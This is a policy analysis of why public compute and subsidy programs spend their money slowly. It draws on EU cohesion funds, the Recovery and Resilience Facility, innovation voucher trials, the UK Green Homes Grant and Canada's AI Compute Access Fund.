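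Even a successful call won't produce GPU-hours soon. If EuroHPC chose the sites at the beginning of 2027 and the builders matched Isambard-AI's pace, the first gigafactory would open around the end of 2028. Matching that pace would be hard, since each site needs roughly eighteen times as many chips as Isambard-AI and enough electricity to run them.

### What a late machine costs

A delay does less harm if the buyer hasn't yet chosen the chips. Researchers still lose the computing they would have had in the meantime, but the program can spend the money on newer chips, much as a voucher program can. This applies to EuroHPC's postponed purchases, as long as EuroHPC commits the money before its seven-year budget period runs out.

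Delays do more harm once a contract specifies a chip, because the chip ages before it runs any jobs. Nvidia was producing the GH200 in 2023. By the time Isambard-AI and JUPITER opened with that chip in 2025, Nvidia was already selling the next generation.

A simple model gives a sense of the size of the loss. Suppose the value of an hour on a chip halves every two years, as newer chips appear and the models that researchers want to study get larger. The value that the chip provides between year *a* and year *b* after purchase is then

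Value = (2 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(−a/2) − 2^(−b/2))

where one unit is a year of computing at the chip's original value. A chip that works from the day of purchase until the end of year five provides about 2.4 units. If it starts a year late and retires on the same date, it provides about 1.5 units. The program loses 20% of the hours but 36% of the value, because the lost hours are the best ones. Keeping the chip for an extra year restores all the hours, but the program still loses 29% of the value.

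The loss depends on how fast chips age. If their value halves every four years instead of every two, the same one-year delay causes a 27% loss when the retirement date stays fixed. For a researcher who runs small models and doesn't need the latest hardware, the loss is closer to 20%, which is what it would be if chips kept their full value. It is larger for an AI safety team that wants to study the newest large models, since an old chip may not have enough memory for them.

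Buyers can reduce this loss by choosing the chip late. A contract can fix the budget and required performance and let the supplier deliver a newer model, although suppliers will charge for the uncertainty and the site must be able to handle different power and cooling needs. Finishing the building and its electricity connection before the chips arrive also helps. Edinburgh's empty building lost little of its usefulness in the ten months before the government restored the project, but £750 million of chips waiting a year for a power connection would lose at least a fifth of their usefulness.

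## What European Union funds show about slow public spending

EuroHPC's low payment rates look less unusual when compared with the rest of the EU budget. The EU has funded its poorer regions through multi-year budgets for decades and publishes how much of each budget it has paid out, so this record is far longer than that of any compute program. Most of the money goes to roads, water plants, training and small firms, which limits the comparison with GPUs. But many of the same governments manage both kinds of spending, and some delays have the same causes.

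### From a seven-year budget to a paid invoice

Cohesion policy is the EU's spending to narrow the gap between richer and poorer regions. EU governments and the European Parliament agree on a seven-year budget and divide most of the cohesion money among countries according to how poor their regions are. Each country then writes programs for spending its share, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, approves them.

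After the Commission approves a program, it commits part of the money each year, whether or not the country has chosen any projects. National or regional offices called managing authorities invite applications and pick projects. The recipient, often a city or a public company, hires and pays contractors, then sends the invoices to the managing authority, which checks them and adds them to a claim to the Commission. The Commission reimburses the EU's share, and the country or the recipient pays the rest, which is called co-financing. The Commission also pays small advances so that programs have cash to start with.

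These commitments are automatic, so the commitment rate is of little use for judging cohesion funds, although a low rate at EuroHPC is a warning sign. The best early indicator for cohesion funds is the share of the money that managing authorities have assigned to specific projects.

Payments bunch at the end of this process even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a city wins approval for a tram line in the third year of a seven-year budget, signs a contract in the fourth and builds from the fifth year to the eighth. It will claim much of the money after the budget period ends, even if it meets every deadline. Any delay in approving the programs or choosing projects pushes the claims even later.

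### Absorption in two budget periods

By the end of 2016, the third year of the 2014–2020 budget, the Commission had paid countries 7% of the total for the EU's five structural and investment funds, which include rural development and fisheries as well as cohesion. By the end of 2020 it had paid 55%, or about €254 billion. India Education Diary's *European Structural and Investment Funds*, a repost of a Commission announcement, reports that the projects' own spending rose from 28% of the budget in 2018 to 56% in 2020. Managing authorities had already assigned 72% of the money to projects by the end of 2018, so most of the money not yet spent was already assigned.

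| Year of the budget period | 2014–2020: assigned to projects | 2014–2020: paid or spent | 2021–2027: assigned to projects | 2021–2027: paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | n/a | 3% | n/a | n/a |
| Third | n/a | 7% | 12% | n/a |
| Fourth | n/a | n/a | 37% | n/a |
| Fifth | 72% | 28% (spent by projects) | 65% | n/a |
| Sixth | 89% | n/a | n/a | About 32% (implied by forecast) |
| Seventh | n/a | 55% | n/a | About 50% (forecast) |

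The European Court of Auditors found that Finland had drawn 79% of its allocation of EU funds by the end of 2020, while Italy, Croatia and Spain had drawn around 45%. National wealth alone can't explain this gap, since Italy and Spain are much richer than several countries that drew money faster. A European Parliament study, summarized in *EU funds* (Madeddu, 2024), found that absorption was also lower than in the previous period and recommended administrative reform and simpler rules.

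The 2021–2027 budget started even more slowly. Countries adopted their programs only in 2022, when unmet legal and planning conditions blocked 22.3% of the allocations. By the end of 2025 the blocked share had fallen to 1.3%, according to the European Commission's *Annual Management and Performance Report for the EU Budget* (2026). The share of the money assigned to projects rose from about 12% at the end of 2023 to 65% two years later (European Commission, *Report on the follow-up to the discharge for the 2024 financial year*, 2026). The earlier programs had reached 72% at the same stage.

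In its *Long-term forecast of future inflows and outflows of the EU budget (2027-2034)* (2026), the European Commission expects to pay about 18% of the cohesion allocations in 2027 and around 50% from 2028 onward, after the period the money was meant for. This implies that it will have paid roughly a third by the end of 2026. The 55% for the earlier period isn't exactly comparable because it includes rural development money, much of which goes out in regular annual payments.

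Some of the recent acceleration came from changes to the rules. In 2025 the EU offered countries extra advances and other incentives to move cohesion money to new priorities such as defense and strategic technologies. Advances raise the payment rate before anyone has built anything. The Commission also credits a faster flow of claims, which is better evidence of progress because claims cover money that recipients have already spent.

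A low absorption rate can also be deliberate. Since 2022, EU governments have suspended 55% of the commitments for three Hungarian cohesion programs over breaches of the rule of law. An auditor who saw only Hungary's absorption rate might blame the low spending on slow officials.

### The decommitment rule

To stop money from sitting unused, the EU cancels commitments that a country doesn't claim in time. Under the current "n+3" rule, the deadline is the end of the third year after the year of the commitment. If the Commission commits €100 million to a program in 2022, the program must cover that sum with claims and advances by 31 December 2025. If it has covered only €80 million, it loses the other €20 million. If a program claims more than it needs to by the deadline, the excess counts toward the next year's commitment. In 2007–2013 most countries had two years, and the EU moved to three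 for 2014–2020.

Countries lose very little money this way. In 2020 the Commission canceled €4.7 million under the five funds, out of a budget of more than €450 billion. It expects to cancel €1.6 billion as the last of the 2014–2020 cohesion programs close. That is more than the €0.5 billion it forecast a year earlier, but less than half a percent of the total. For 2021–2027 it expects to cancel €0.4 billion.

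These losses could be small because the rule works and the threat gets countries to finish their projects, but a managing authority can also meet the deadline by choosing projects that produce invoices quickly. An official might have €20 million left to claim and ten months to do it. A new laboratory needs land, permits and a tender, and would produce almost no invoices by December. A road that the region is already building with its own money can produce them within weeks. Choosing the road avoids the loss, but the EU then pays for something that would have been built anyway. Governments made the same choice in the last years of the 2007–2013 budget.

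The deadline falls on 31 December every year, so programs close to the limit submit large claims in the autumn, when managing authorities have the least time to check them. In theory, quarterly deadlines would spread the work, but they would also penalize programs for ordinary construction delays.

When many countries are at risk, the EU tends to loosen the rules. During the pandemic, it let them redirect unspent money and allowed EU funds to cover the full cost of projects. Payments sped up, but they had been accelerating since 2017 as projects matured, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the new rules. In the 2025 review, 25 countries moved €34.6 billion, including €15.2 billion to competitiveness and €11.9 billion to defense. Moving money away from stalled projects is sensible, but a country that expects the EU to loosen the rules again has less reason to prepare projects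 early.

### Paying for milestones instead of costs

In 2021 the EU tried a different way of paying through the Recovery and Resilience Facility (RRF), its main pandemic recovery fund. The RRF gives countries grants and loans when they meet the milestones and targets in their national plans. A milestone is a step such as passing a law or signing a contract, and a target is a number, such as homes renovated. The Commission checks whether the country has met them and doesn't ask for invoices. Countries could receive up to 13% of their money in advance, and they had until 31 August 2026 to meet all their milestones and targets.

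Paying for milestones should be faster than reimbursing costs, because nobody has to collect and verify millions of receipts. But the money goes to a national treasury and may reach a builder or small firm much later. If a government gets €100 million for signing a construction contract, the Commission records the whole sum as paid before the contractor has done any work.

In September 2024 the European Court of Auditors reported on the first three years of the EU's recovery fund. By the end of 2023, halfway through the fund's lifetime, the Commission had transferred €213 billion, less than a third of the total. According to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors disagree with Commission about absorption of recovery funding*, 15 countries told the auditors how much they had passed on, and almost half of the money they had received had not reached its final recipients. The widely repeated figure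 of "about half" therefore describes those 15 countries and may not hold for the other 12.

Countries had also finished 24% of the planned measures late or left them unfinished, and seven countries had received no milestone payments. Soler and Genovese, in *Two member states still haven't received post-pandemic funding, say EU auditors*, attribute the delays to political turmoil, uncertainty about the rules and weak administrative capacity. The Netherlands, for example, waited for coalition talks to produce a government that would support its plan. Inflation and supply shortages added to the delays.

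The Commission disagreed with the auditors that progress was slow. It estimated that countries had met around 40% of their milestones and targets by 1 September 2024 and would reach 59% by the end of that year. The auditors were less optimistic because countries had done the easier steps first, such as passing laws and signing contracts, and had left construction until last. They also warned that a country could collect a lot of money for a project it never finished. The Commission replied that it had no legal basis to recover payments for milestones that a country had met and not reversed.

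The fund has since done better than the auditors feared, at least on payments. By October 2026 the European Commission had paid out €450 billion, or 79% of the total, and was assessing 32 requests for the other €123 billion, according to its *Recovery and Resilience Facility Annual Report 2026* (2026). All 27 countries met the deadline for their final requests. Sweden had not applied for a payment by the end of 2023 but completed its whole plan by the deadline, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pandemic recovery enters final stretch as clock ticking on payments* (2026).

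However, the auditors were right about the rush at the end. In September 2026, the last month of a program that lasted more than five years, the Commission received 21 final requests worth €105.4 billion, or 18% of the fund, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s €573b recovery fund nears completion as final requests submitted* (2026). The Commission must finish paying by 31 December, so its staff have about three months to check the hardest third of the commitments. It has already suspended payment for six of the 75 commitments in one Romanian request because Romania had not met them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU withholds part of €2.67b funds for Romania over unmet reforms* (2026).

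The Commission's 2024 forecast now looks too optimistic. By October 2026 it had confirmed 4,082 of almost 6,000 milestones and targets, or 68%, but it had forecast 59% for a date nearly two years earlier. Progress may have slowed, or the forecast may have included steps that countries had reported but the Commission hadn't yet checked.

The 79% also depends on a total that shrank. The fund could originally have provided up to €723.8 billion in loans and grants, but countries didn't want all the loans, and the total fell to €573 billion. The Commission had paid 62% of the original total. The smaller total is probably the fairer measure, because a country that turns down a loan it doesn't need isn't wasting anything. But governments also revised their plans, moved money to projects that were closer to completion and adjusted their milestones. A program can therefore end near 100% partly because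 it dropped work it wasn't going to finish.

Much less is known about when the money reached the people doing the work. Portugal had paid its beneficiaries €13.8 billion by early August 2026, with less than a month left to complete its plan, according to RTP's *Reta final de execução. PRR desembolsa 13.791 milhões de euros até agosto* (2026). The plan is worth about €22 billion, so more than a third was still unpaid. Some of that lag is normal, because contractors often send their last invoices after they finish.

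The same figure is hard to produce for the whole EU. The Commission doesn't collect data on what each measure cost, even when national governments have it, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU’s multi-billion COVID fund not transparent enough* (2026). Each country publishes a list of its 100 largest recipients, but more than half are public bodies such as ministries, and the lists omit the contractors they pay. In several countries, most of the completed measures the auditors sampled cost less than the estimates the payments were based on.

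A compute program could avoid some paperwork by paying when projects reach milestones. EuroHPC was late paying its research grants in 2024 because it was late checking recipients' reports, and a simple test of whether a project had delivered would have been quicker. The choice of milestone matters more for machines, because a government that pays the host when a supercomputer passes its acceptance tests may end up with a working machine that stands idle. It could hold back part of the money until users have run an agreed number of GPU-hours, but the host would then want some control over who gets access.

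### Does better administration speed up spending?

Auditors usually list "weak administrative capacity" among the causes of delay, meaning too few staff, poor training and high turnover. *Evaluating the Determinants of EU Funds Absorption across Old and New Member States* (Incaltarau, Pascariu and Surubaru, 2020) compared EU countries over time and found that those with more effective governments absorbed more of their EU money. This supports the auditors, but effective governments also tend to have better-prepared cities and contractors, so hiring more officials might by itself help less than the comparison suggests.

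Better absorption doesn't guarantee better results. *Absorptive Capacity and the Growth and Investment Effects of Regional Transfers* (Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich, 2013) estimates the growth effects of EU transfers using a rule that gave the largest transfers to regions whose income per person was below 75% of the EU average. A region at 74% qualified, while an otherwise similar region at 76% normally didn't, so the difference in their later growth is a good estimate of the transfers' effect. Economists call this approach a regression discontinuity design.

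The team then estimated how the effect varied with the education of a region's workers and the quality of its government. The transfers raised growth in income per person in only about 30% of the regions, and raised investment in only about 21%. These were the regions with enough skilled workers and good enough institutions. The effect varied widely between regions, which an evaluation that reported only the average would have missed.

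*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2012), by the same economists, found that transfers to 36% of the recipient regions were so large that moving some of the money to other regions would have raised total growth. In 18%, a smaller transfer would not have reduced the region's own growth. A higher absorption rate is not an achievement in a region that can't use more money well.

These results cover budgets up to 2006 and measure growth, which a compute program doesn't aim at directly. But compute funding also seems likely to need skilled people to be useful. A university with experienced research engineers can start using a large award within days, while one without them may spend months getting its software to run. If a program gives both the same number of GPU-hours, the results will probably be very different.

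*Effectiveness of cohesion policy* (Darvas, Mathieu Collin and Mazza, 2019) compared about two dozen project characteristics with regional growth. Regions that grew faster than expected tended to have longer projects and lower national co-financing. This is only an association, and regions with good prospects may attract different projects. Still, it is a reason to doubt rules that push managers toward the projects they can finish fastest.

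### Which causes apply to compute programs

Thin staffing is the clearest parallel between European Union funds and public compute programs. EuroHPC has struggled to fill its posts. Hiring is harder for a compute program than for a regional roads office because it needs people who understand both procurement and computer hardware. Recipients also need administrative capacity, and a small laboratory has no grants department to prepare claims.

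Late rules cause similar delays. The 2021–2027 cohesion period was into its second year before countries had approved programs, and EU governments had to change EuroHPC's founding law before EuroHPC could invite bids for gigafactories. In both cases, politicians announced the money before officials had the legal power to spend it. A legislature could avoid this by passing the rules with the budget, though it would have to settle difficult questions earlier.

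Co-financing slows both kinds of program because a second party has to find money at the right time. EuroHPC needs national governments to pay half the cost of its machines, so a late budget vote in one country can delay a purchase. For firms, the obstacle is usually cash. A city can borrow against a promised EU reimbursement, but a young company that must pay its cloud bill before claiming the money back may not be able to. Co-financing does give recipients a reason to avoid useless projects, since they pay part of the cost. Experience during the pandemic suggests governments can cut the recipient's share when cash is short and restore it later.

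The Commission accepts that overlapping programs may have caused some of the delay in cohesion spending, because countries may have put their recovery plans first. One likely reason is that the recovery fund had to close in 2026, while the cohesion programs had longer to run. Compute programs could face a similar problem. A ministry that is preparing a gigafactory bid, hosting an AI Factory and running its own national scheme may have only one small team to write the tenders. The newest program with the nearest deadline would probably get most of the team's time.

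Delay does more harm to a chip purchase than to a road project. A road that opens three years late deprives drivers of three years of use, but it can then carry as much traffic as if it had opened on time. If a chip's value halves every two years, one that arrived three years after the contract specified it, at the end of an n+3 period, would start work with about 35% of its original value. A deadline that is reasonable for construction would therefore be much too long for a GPU order.

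Construction budgets often lose value while unspent because building costs rise, as they did during the recovery fund's early years. A compute program that has not yet contracted for a particular chip can still buy a newer one, so it has lost less by waiting than a slow cohesion program has, unless researchers needed the computing in the meantime.

Unused machine time is the worst case because it can't be saved. Countries could move €34.6 billion between cohesion priorities in 2025 because the money was still available. An operator can reassign next month's free GPU-hours but not last month's. An annual review is therefore too slow for a running machine, though it may be adequate for a construction budget.

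If a compute program copied the decommitment rule, a university that had to claim its cloud subsidy by December could submit bills for computing it would have bought anyway, the equivalent of the half-built road. The rule would do less harm if it set a deadline for signing contracts, which a program can demand within a year, and let later payments follow the supplier's deliveries. A program with more good applicants than money could also offer canceled funds to the next project on its list, whereas many regional offices have to look for one.

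## What voucher schemes show about low take-up

Innovation vouchers, insulation grants and cloud computing subsidies are all demand-driven, meaning the government pays only after people have applied, qualified, found a supplier and claimed. An EU regional office that falls behind on its spending can look for projects, but a voucher office mostly has to wait for applicants. Results vary widely. In a Dutch pilot, ten firms applied for every voucher, while the UK government expected to spend about a sixth of the £1.5 billion it had set aside for vouchers to insulate and heat homes.

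### Where a demand-driven subsidy loses money

Someone who is eligible for a voucher first has to hear about it and decide that it is worth the trouble of applying. Officials then approve or reject the application. The winner has to find a supplier who is allowed to take part and has time to do the work, and either the winner or the supplier has to claim the money before the voucher expires. The share of the budget that the government ends up spending is

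Share spent = (applications ÷ planned awards) × (approved ÷ applications) × (redeemed ÷ approved) × (average payment ÷ planned payment)

Several shortfalls that might not worry an official individually can together leave most of a voucher budget unspent. Suppose a government sets aside £10 million for 2,000 vouchers of £5,000. If 1,600 firms apply, officials approve 75% of them, 80% of the winners use their vouchers and the average claim is £4,500, the government spends £4.3 million, or 43% of the budget.

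The applications ratio can be higher than one, because a popular scheme attracts more applicants than it has vouchers. The extra applicants can make up for later losses if officials keep a waiting list and offer the people on it the vouchers that winners turn down.

### Vouchers that firms won in a lottery

In September 2004, the Dutch economics ministry offered small and medium-sized firms 100 vouchers worth up to €7,500 each, to spend on research at universities and other public institutes. The ministry had planned to serve firms in order of arrival, but 1,044 applied on the first day, so a notary drew lots. Because winners and losers differed only by chance, a large gap between them afterward is very probably the effect of the voucher.

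Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg (2006), in *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science*, surveyed 71 of the voucher winners and 242 of the losers the following spring. Winners had three months to commission a project, and 87% did. Over the same three months, 8% of the losers commissioned one with their own money. So out of every ten vouchers, roughly eight paid for research firms would not otherwise have bought, one paid for research they would have bought anyway, and one went unused.

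The ministry made applying easy. Firms filled in a short form, with no project plan and no commitment to spend their own money, and the ministry estimated the total paperwork at 30 minutes. A roughly one-in-ten chance of €7,500 is worth about €720, which is a good return on half an hour. The voucher also helped by addressing the main obstacle, which was cost. Among firms that had never commissioned public research, 42% said it cost too much, and only 7% said they didn't know an institute or person to contact.

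The survey missed 29 of the 100 voucher winners. If none of them used their vouchers, the redemption rate was 62%, not 87%. About a tenth of the winners who used a voucher said they would have commissioned the same project later anyway, so the voucher only brought their projects forward.

Nesta, a British innovation charity, ran a similar lottery around Manchester in 2009 and 2010. Winners received £4,000 to spend with a local design, advertising or other creative business they had never worked with, and had to add at least £1,000 of their own. *Creative Credits* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2013) reported that more than 2,000 firms inquired and 672 made eligible applications, or about one in six of the region's eligible firms. Of the 150 winners, 144 commissioned a project within the allowed four to five months, compared with 36 of the 301 losers in the survey. The credit raised the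 chance of going ahead by 84 percentage points.

The 96% redemption rate slightly overstates take-up, because Nesta replaced winners who turned down their credits with others from a reserve list. A program that wants to spend its budget should do the same, but an evaluator should also count the offers that the first winners declined.

The tests in Manchester and the Netherlands were small. In *Subsidized R&D Collaboration*, Kleine, Heite and Rosendahl Huber (2022) studied a randomized trial of a nationwide UK scheme that gave firms in any industry up to £5,000 to hire outside experts. Evaluations in several countries have found that vouchers increase innovation activity in the short run, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which promotes randomized trials in innovation policy.

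A large program may still not fill up as fast as these pilots did. The Dutch ministry quadrupled the number of vouchers to 400 in its second round, in March 2005, and 1,700 firms applied on the opening day. That was enough to exhaust the budget again, but applications per voucher fell from ten to four. Cornet and colleagues warned that the firms that rush to apply for a pilot may already have a research question in mind, while firms that come later may not. The two pilots were also tiny. Nesta gave out £600,000, which a government can do without having to persuade reluctant firms to apply.

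### How long the effects lasted

Six months after the Manchester projects ended, 72% of the winners had recently introduced a new or improved product or service, compared with 56% of the losers. The gap for new processes was about as large. By twelve months, the product gap had narrowed, with 71% of winners and 63% of losers reporting one, a difference that could easily be chance. Slightly more losers than winners had introduced a new process. Winners were also no more likely than losers to be working with creative businesses.

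What Works Growth, a British center that reviews evidence on local economic policy, concluded that the credits had no long-term impact. That may be a bit too firm, because only 274 firms answered all four surveys, too few to detect a modest effect. The winners' average lead over the losers in sales growth was also larger at twelve months than at six, though still not statistically significant. More than half of the winners expected to need at least another year to get the full benefit, although grant recipients have some reason to be optimistic.

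In interviews, some Manchester firms described their projects as one-off purchases of work that any supplier could have done. Others had trouble communicating with their creative partner and thought Nesta should have helped them find a suitable one. Nesta had deliberately kept this help to a minimum and had firms search an online gallery of suppliers themselves.

The Dutch evidence is harder to interpret. Cornet, van der Steeg and Vroomen (2007) found that the voucher led firms to commission one study but not to cooperate with public institutes more often over the next year and a half. Half of the 2004 winners didn't respond to that survey. A much later study, summarized by the Innovation Growth Lab, found lasting gains in employment and possibly in turnover, but no measurable gain in productivity. Both findings could be right, since a firm can grow after one useful project without returning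 to a university.

The strongest finding from the trials is that firms used most of the vouchers, mostly for work they would not otherwise have paid for. The evidence that a small subsidy turns recipients into regular customers is much weaker, so a government that plans to withdraw its subsidy after a year or two shouldn't assume that recipients will then pay the full price.

### The Green Homes Grant

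In July 2020, the UK government announced £1.5 billion of vouchers to help homeowners in England pay for insulation and low-carbon heating. It wanted to support jobs during the pandemic and expected to reach 600,000 homes within about six months. A voucher covered up to two-thirds of the cost, with a limit of £5,000, or £10,000 for low-income households. Homeowners had to find a certified installer, get a quote and apply, then wait for the voucher before work could start. The installer claimed the money afterward.

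The final figures come from Ipsos' *Evaluation of the Green Homes Grant Voucher Scheme (GHGVS)* (2023), which the government commissioned.

| Stage | Households | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Original target | 600,000 | n/a |
| Applied | 113,736 | 19% |
| Neither rejected nor withdrawn | 61,654 | 54% |
| Had work installed | 43,168 | 70% |

The scheme reached 7% of its target. Households dropped out at every step. Even if officials had approved every application and every winner had used the voucher, the scheme would have reached only 19% of its target.

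The target of 600,000 homes was far too high for the £1.5 billion budget, which allowed only £2,500 per home. In 2021, the department in charge expected to pay out £256 million for 47,500 homes, or about £5,400 each, according to the National Audit Office's *Green Homes Grant Voucher Scheme* (2021). At that price, the whole budget would have covered about 280,000 homes, so more than half of the shortfall in homes would have remained even if the government had spent every pound. This is also why the scheme was expected to spend 17% of its budget but reach only about 8% of its target number of homes.

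Officials had 12 weeks to design the scheme, consult installers, hire an administrator and launch. They chose the company ICF to process applications. No bidder expected to have the full digital system ready by opening day. ICF said it could adapt its existing software in six and a half weeks, while others wanted at least 15. The full system was still not in place when the scheme closed, so staff processed far more applications by hand than planned. People who applied in the first month waited an average of 137 days for a voucher, compared with 50 days for those who applied in March 2021.

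Under the contract, the department paid ICF its costs plus a margin, which gave the company no financial reason to process applications quickly. ICF told the auditors that the department's requirements were complex and unclear, and that some changed after the bidding.

Much of the delay came from the rules. Staff had to check that the applicant owned the home, that the quote was detailed enough to rule out fraud, that the price was reasonable, and that the installer was certified for the job. If anything was missing, they wrote back and waited for a reply. By August 2021, 52% of the voucher applications that had reached a decision had ended in rejection or withdrawal.

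Homeowners also struggled to find installers. Installers had to register with TrustMark, a quality scheme for tradespeople, get certified to a technical standard, and then join the voucher scheme. When the scheme opened, 880 potential installers were registered with TrustMark, but only 248 had joined the voucher scheme five weeks later. For seven types of work, including several kinds of insulation, there were more than 100 live applications for each registered installer. Many installers saw little point in spending time and money on certification for a scheme due to last six months. The department paid for training, but courses began only in early 2021, halfway through the scheme's original six months.

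Many households seem to have been interested in the scheme but put off applying. Applications fell to their lowest level in January 2021, as the country went back into lockdown and newspapers reported the delays. They peaked in March, and almost half of that month's applications arrived in the last few days, after the government had said it was about to close the scheme. Many of these households probably applied in a hurry, so they would not necessarily all have gone ahead. Of all the households that applied to the scheme, 62% never had any work installed.

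The department's investment committee rejected the business case two days before the launch, because the digital system was unfinished and it doubted that officials could spend £1.5 billion by March. The department's most senior official approved the launch anyway, reasoning that fixed costs were low, so the scheme would be good value even if it didn't spend all its money. That was partly right, since the government kept most of the £1.5 billion. But running the scheme cost £50.5 million, or more than £1,000 for each home it was expected to improve.

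Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (2021) called the 12-week timetable unrealistic and said poor consultation had made the scheme too complex. The National Audit Office largely agreed, and added that the government had never settled whether it mainly wanted jobs or lower emissions. Homeowners had to choose a major improvement, such as insulation, before they could get help with windows or doors. The rule sensibly avoided paying for windows that people would have bought anyway, but window fitters could have hired faster than the rest of the industry.

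The government did much better with three other building programs that it announced at the same time. The department awarded all £1.56 billion of their funding to councils and other public bodies. A later £75 million round closed after six days because it had too many applications. Officials had been planning these programs since 2019, and councils employ staff to write bids. Awarding money is easier than getting work finished, though, so the comparison somewhat favors these programs.

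### Awards that nobody claims

The Green Homes Grant lost 18,475 households, 30% of those officials had approved, because their vouchers expired. In the two lottery pilots, winners left 13% and 4% of their vouchers unused. Those winners had plenty of suppliers to choose from and didn't have to wait months for an answer.

Help to Grow: Digital, which gave small UK firms a discount on approved business software, closed early in 2023 after few firms took it up. The US E-Rate program helps schools and libraries pay for internet access, and congressional auditors found that applicants had left committed money unclaimed. Until officials cancel an unclaimed commitment, the program looks fully subscribed in its accounts, and they can't offer the money to a school further down the list.

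An expiry date solves that problem by releasing the money, but it has to allow for the time suppliers need. A firm that can sign up with a supplier online might need a few weeks, while a homeowner waiting for one of a handful of certified installers could easily need a year. A voucher office can also ask winners halfway through whether they still intend to use their award, which costs very little.

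### Do hurdles improve targeting?

Researchers use the term administrative burden for the effort of getting something from the state. They usually divide it into the work of learning about a program, the work of complying with its rules, and the stress of dealing with it. Homeowners who applied for a Green Homes Grant had to work out which improvements qualified, collect the right documents, and then wait for months without knowing whether they would get the money. Homeowners and installers made more than 3,000 complaints in seven months.

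Economists have argued since the 1980s that some burden can be useful. If a subsidy is very easy to get, people who hardly need it will take it, while a tedious application puts them off and leaves more for those who value it most. A simple way to put this is that someone applies if

*p* × *b* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *b* is what the subsidy is worth to the applicant and *c* is the cost of applying.

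An application process selects for need when all laboratories find it equally hard, but for administrative skill when they don't. Suppose two laboratories each have an even chance of winning a £5,000 voucher. One has other sources of money, so the voucher is worth only £2,000 to it. The other has none and values the voucher at £4,500. Their expected gains are £1,000 and £2,250, so if applying takes £1,500 of staff time, only the laboratory that needs the money applies. But if the richer laboratory has a grants office that can fill in the form for £500, while the poorer one would need £2,500 of time from three employees who have never done it before, only the richer laboratory applies.

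The voucher trials give little reason to think that extra hurdles improve targeting. The Dutch ministry asked for almost nothing, and about eight in ten vouchers paid for additional research. Nesta required a contribution and a new supplier, and its share was only slightly higher. The two schemes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the contribution, but they show no sign of a large gain. Bakhshi and colleagues also cite a European Commission project on support for manufacturers in seven regions. Firms that received support at random benefited, but firms that officials had selected in the usual way did not.

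Take-up can be uneven even when applying is easy. In Manchester, about half of the eligible firms with 10 to 50 employees applied, compared with one in eight of the smaller firms and one in sixteen of the larger ones. Perhaps the smaller firms had no staff to spare, and £4,000 was too little to interest the larger ones.

One piece of evidence in favor of hurdles comes from the Green Homes Grant. Ipsos surveyed 114 applicants who had made improvements outside the scheme, or were planning or considering doing so. The most common reason, which 35% gave, was that the voucher took too long. Some of these people could evidently pay for the work themselves, so the delay may have saved the government from subsidizing them. But this group was only about 40 people, some of whom had done nothing yet, and the delay also held up households that couldn't afford the work without a voucher.

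Some hurdles exist to prevent fraud or bad work. TrustMark auditors inspected about 1,220 Green Homes Grant installations, and 84% of their checks were passes. Some of the rest were checks they couldn't do without pulling up floors. Nobody has compared these homes with similar work by uncertified installers, so it is hard to say how much the certification rule, which led to a shortage of installers, improved quality.

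Checking a sample of recipients after they have spent the money would catch some of the same problems without slowing down everyone else. This is easier to justify for a £5,000 voucher than for a £500,000 grant. When a scheme has too many eligible applicants, a lottery is cheap to run and also gives evaluators a comparison group, but officials may fund a trivial project over an important one.

Requiring recipients to pay part of the cost is probably the easiest hurdle to justify. Three-quarters of the Dutch winners spent none of their own money, and Cornet and colleagues suggested that a required contribution would leave only firms that expected to benefit from the research. But a contribution also excludes applicants with a good project and no cash, so it should be small where the intended recipients are poor.

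### What the evidence says about each design feature

None of these schemes varied one rule at a time, so the evidence for the effect of any single rule is weaker than the evidence that vouchers work.

| Design feature | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow eligibility | Almost half of Green Homes Grant households were rejected or withdrew (Ipsos), but slow processing was also to blame. The Dutch scheme had few restrictions and filled up in a day (Cornet and colleagues). | Weak |
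| Short windows | A six-month scheme discouraged installers from getting certified (National Audit Office). Winners in Manchester had under five months and nearly all of them met the deadline (Bakhshi and colleagues). Short windows seem to do harm mainly when suppliers have to invest first. | Moderate |
| Supplier approval | Only 248 installers had joined five weeks after the launch, and some types of work had over 100 applications per installer (National Audit Office). | Moderate to strong on the shortage; weak on whether approval improved quality |
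| Cost-sharing | 96% of winners used their credits when they had to add at least £1,000 (Bakhshi and colleagues), and 87% used their vouchers when they had to add nothing (Cornet and colleagues). Neither figure covers firms that the cost put off from applying. | Weak |
| Payment in arrears | Green Homes Grant installers complained of late payment, and by August 2021 about one in eight completed jobs was still unpaid (National Audit Office). Nobody measured how many installers stayed away because of it. | Weak |
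| Expiry dates | Vouchers expired for 30% of the households that had passed the checks (Ipsos). Some of them might never have gone ahead, even with more time. | Moderate on the size of the loss; weak on the cause |

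## Compute vouchers, grants and cloud credits

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund made its first awards 17 months after it was announced. The UK opened the whole of its Isambard-AI supercomputer about 23 months after naming the site. Canada had expected the fund to deliver GPU-hours sooner than a new supercomputer would, because a government that pays for cloud computing doesn't have to build anything. The C$300 million fund was supposed to meet firms' near-term needs, according to the Government of Canada (2025). The country's C$2 billion computing strategy also set aside up to C$705 million for a public supercomputer and up to C$700 million for data centers, which would take years.

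### Seventeen months to the first award

| Date | Event | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | Government announces the C$300 million fund | 0 |
| 25 June 2025 | Applications open | 7 |
| 31 July 2025 | Applications close | 8 |
| 12 May 2026 | First awards: C$66 million to 44 firms, 22% of the fund | 17 |
| 4 June 2026 | New AI strategy promises another C$700 million | 18 |
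| 26 November 2026 | C$52 million for 45 more firms; total C$118 million, 39% of the original fund | 24 |

Firms had five weeks to apply, and officials then took more than nine months to announce a winner. According to ISED's *Program Guide* (2025), the department had aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days of the closing date, which would have meant mid-December 2025 at the latest.

The delay was slightly shorter than the public announcement suggests. ISED's record of its funding agreements includes one with Mycroft, a Toronto cybersecurity company, that runs from 13 March 2026, about three months after the target but two months before the minister presented the first winners. The title and date of ISED's *Update on AI Compute Access Fund Project Selection* (2026) indicate that officials were still asking the minister for a decision on project selection in late April.

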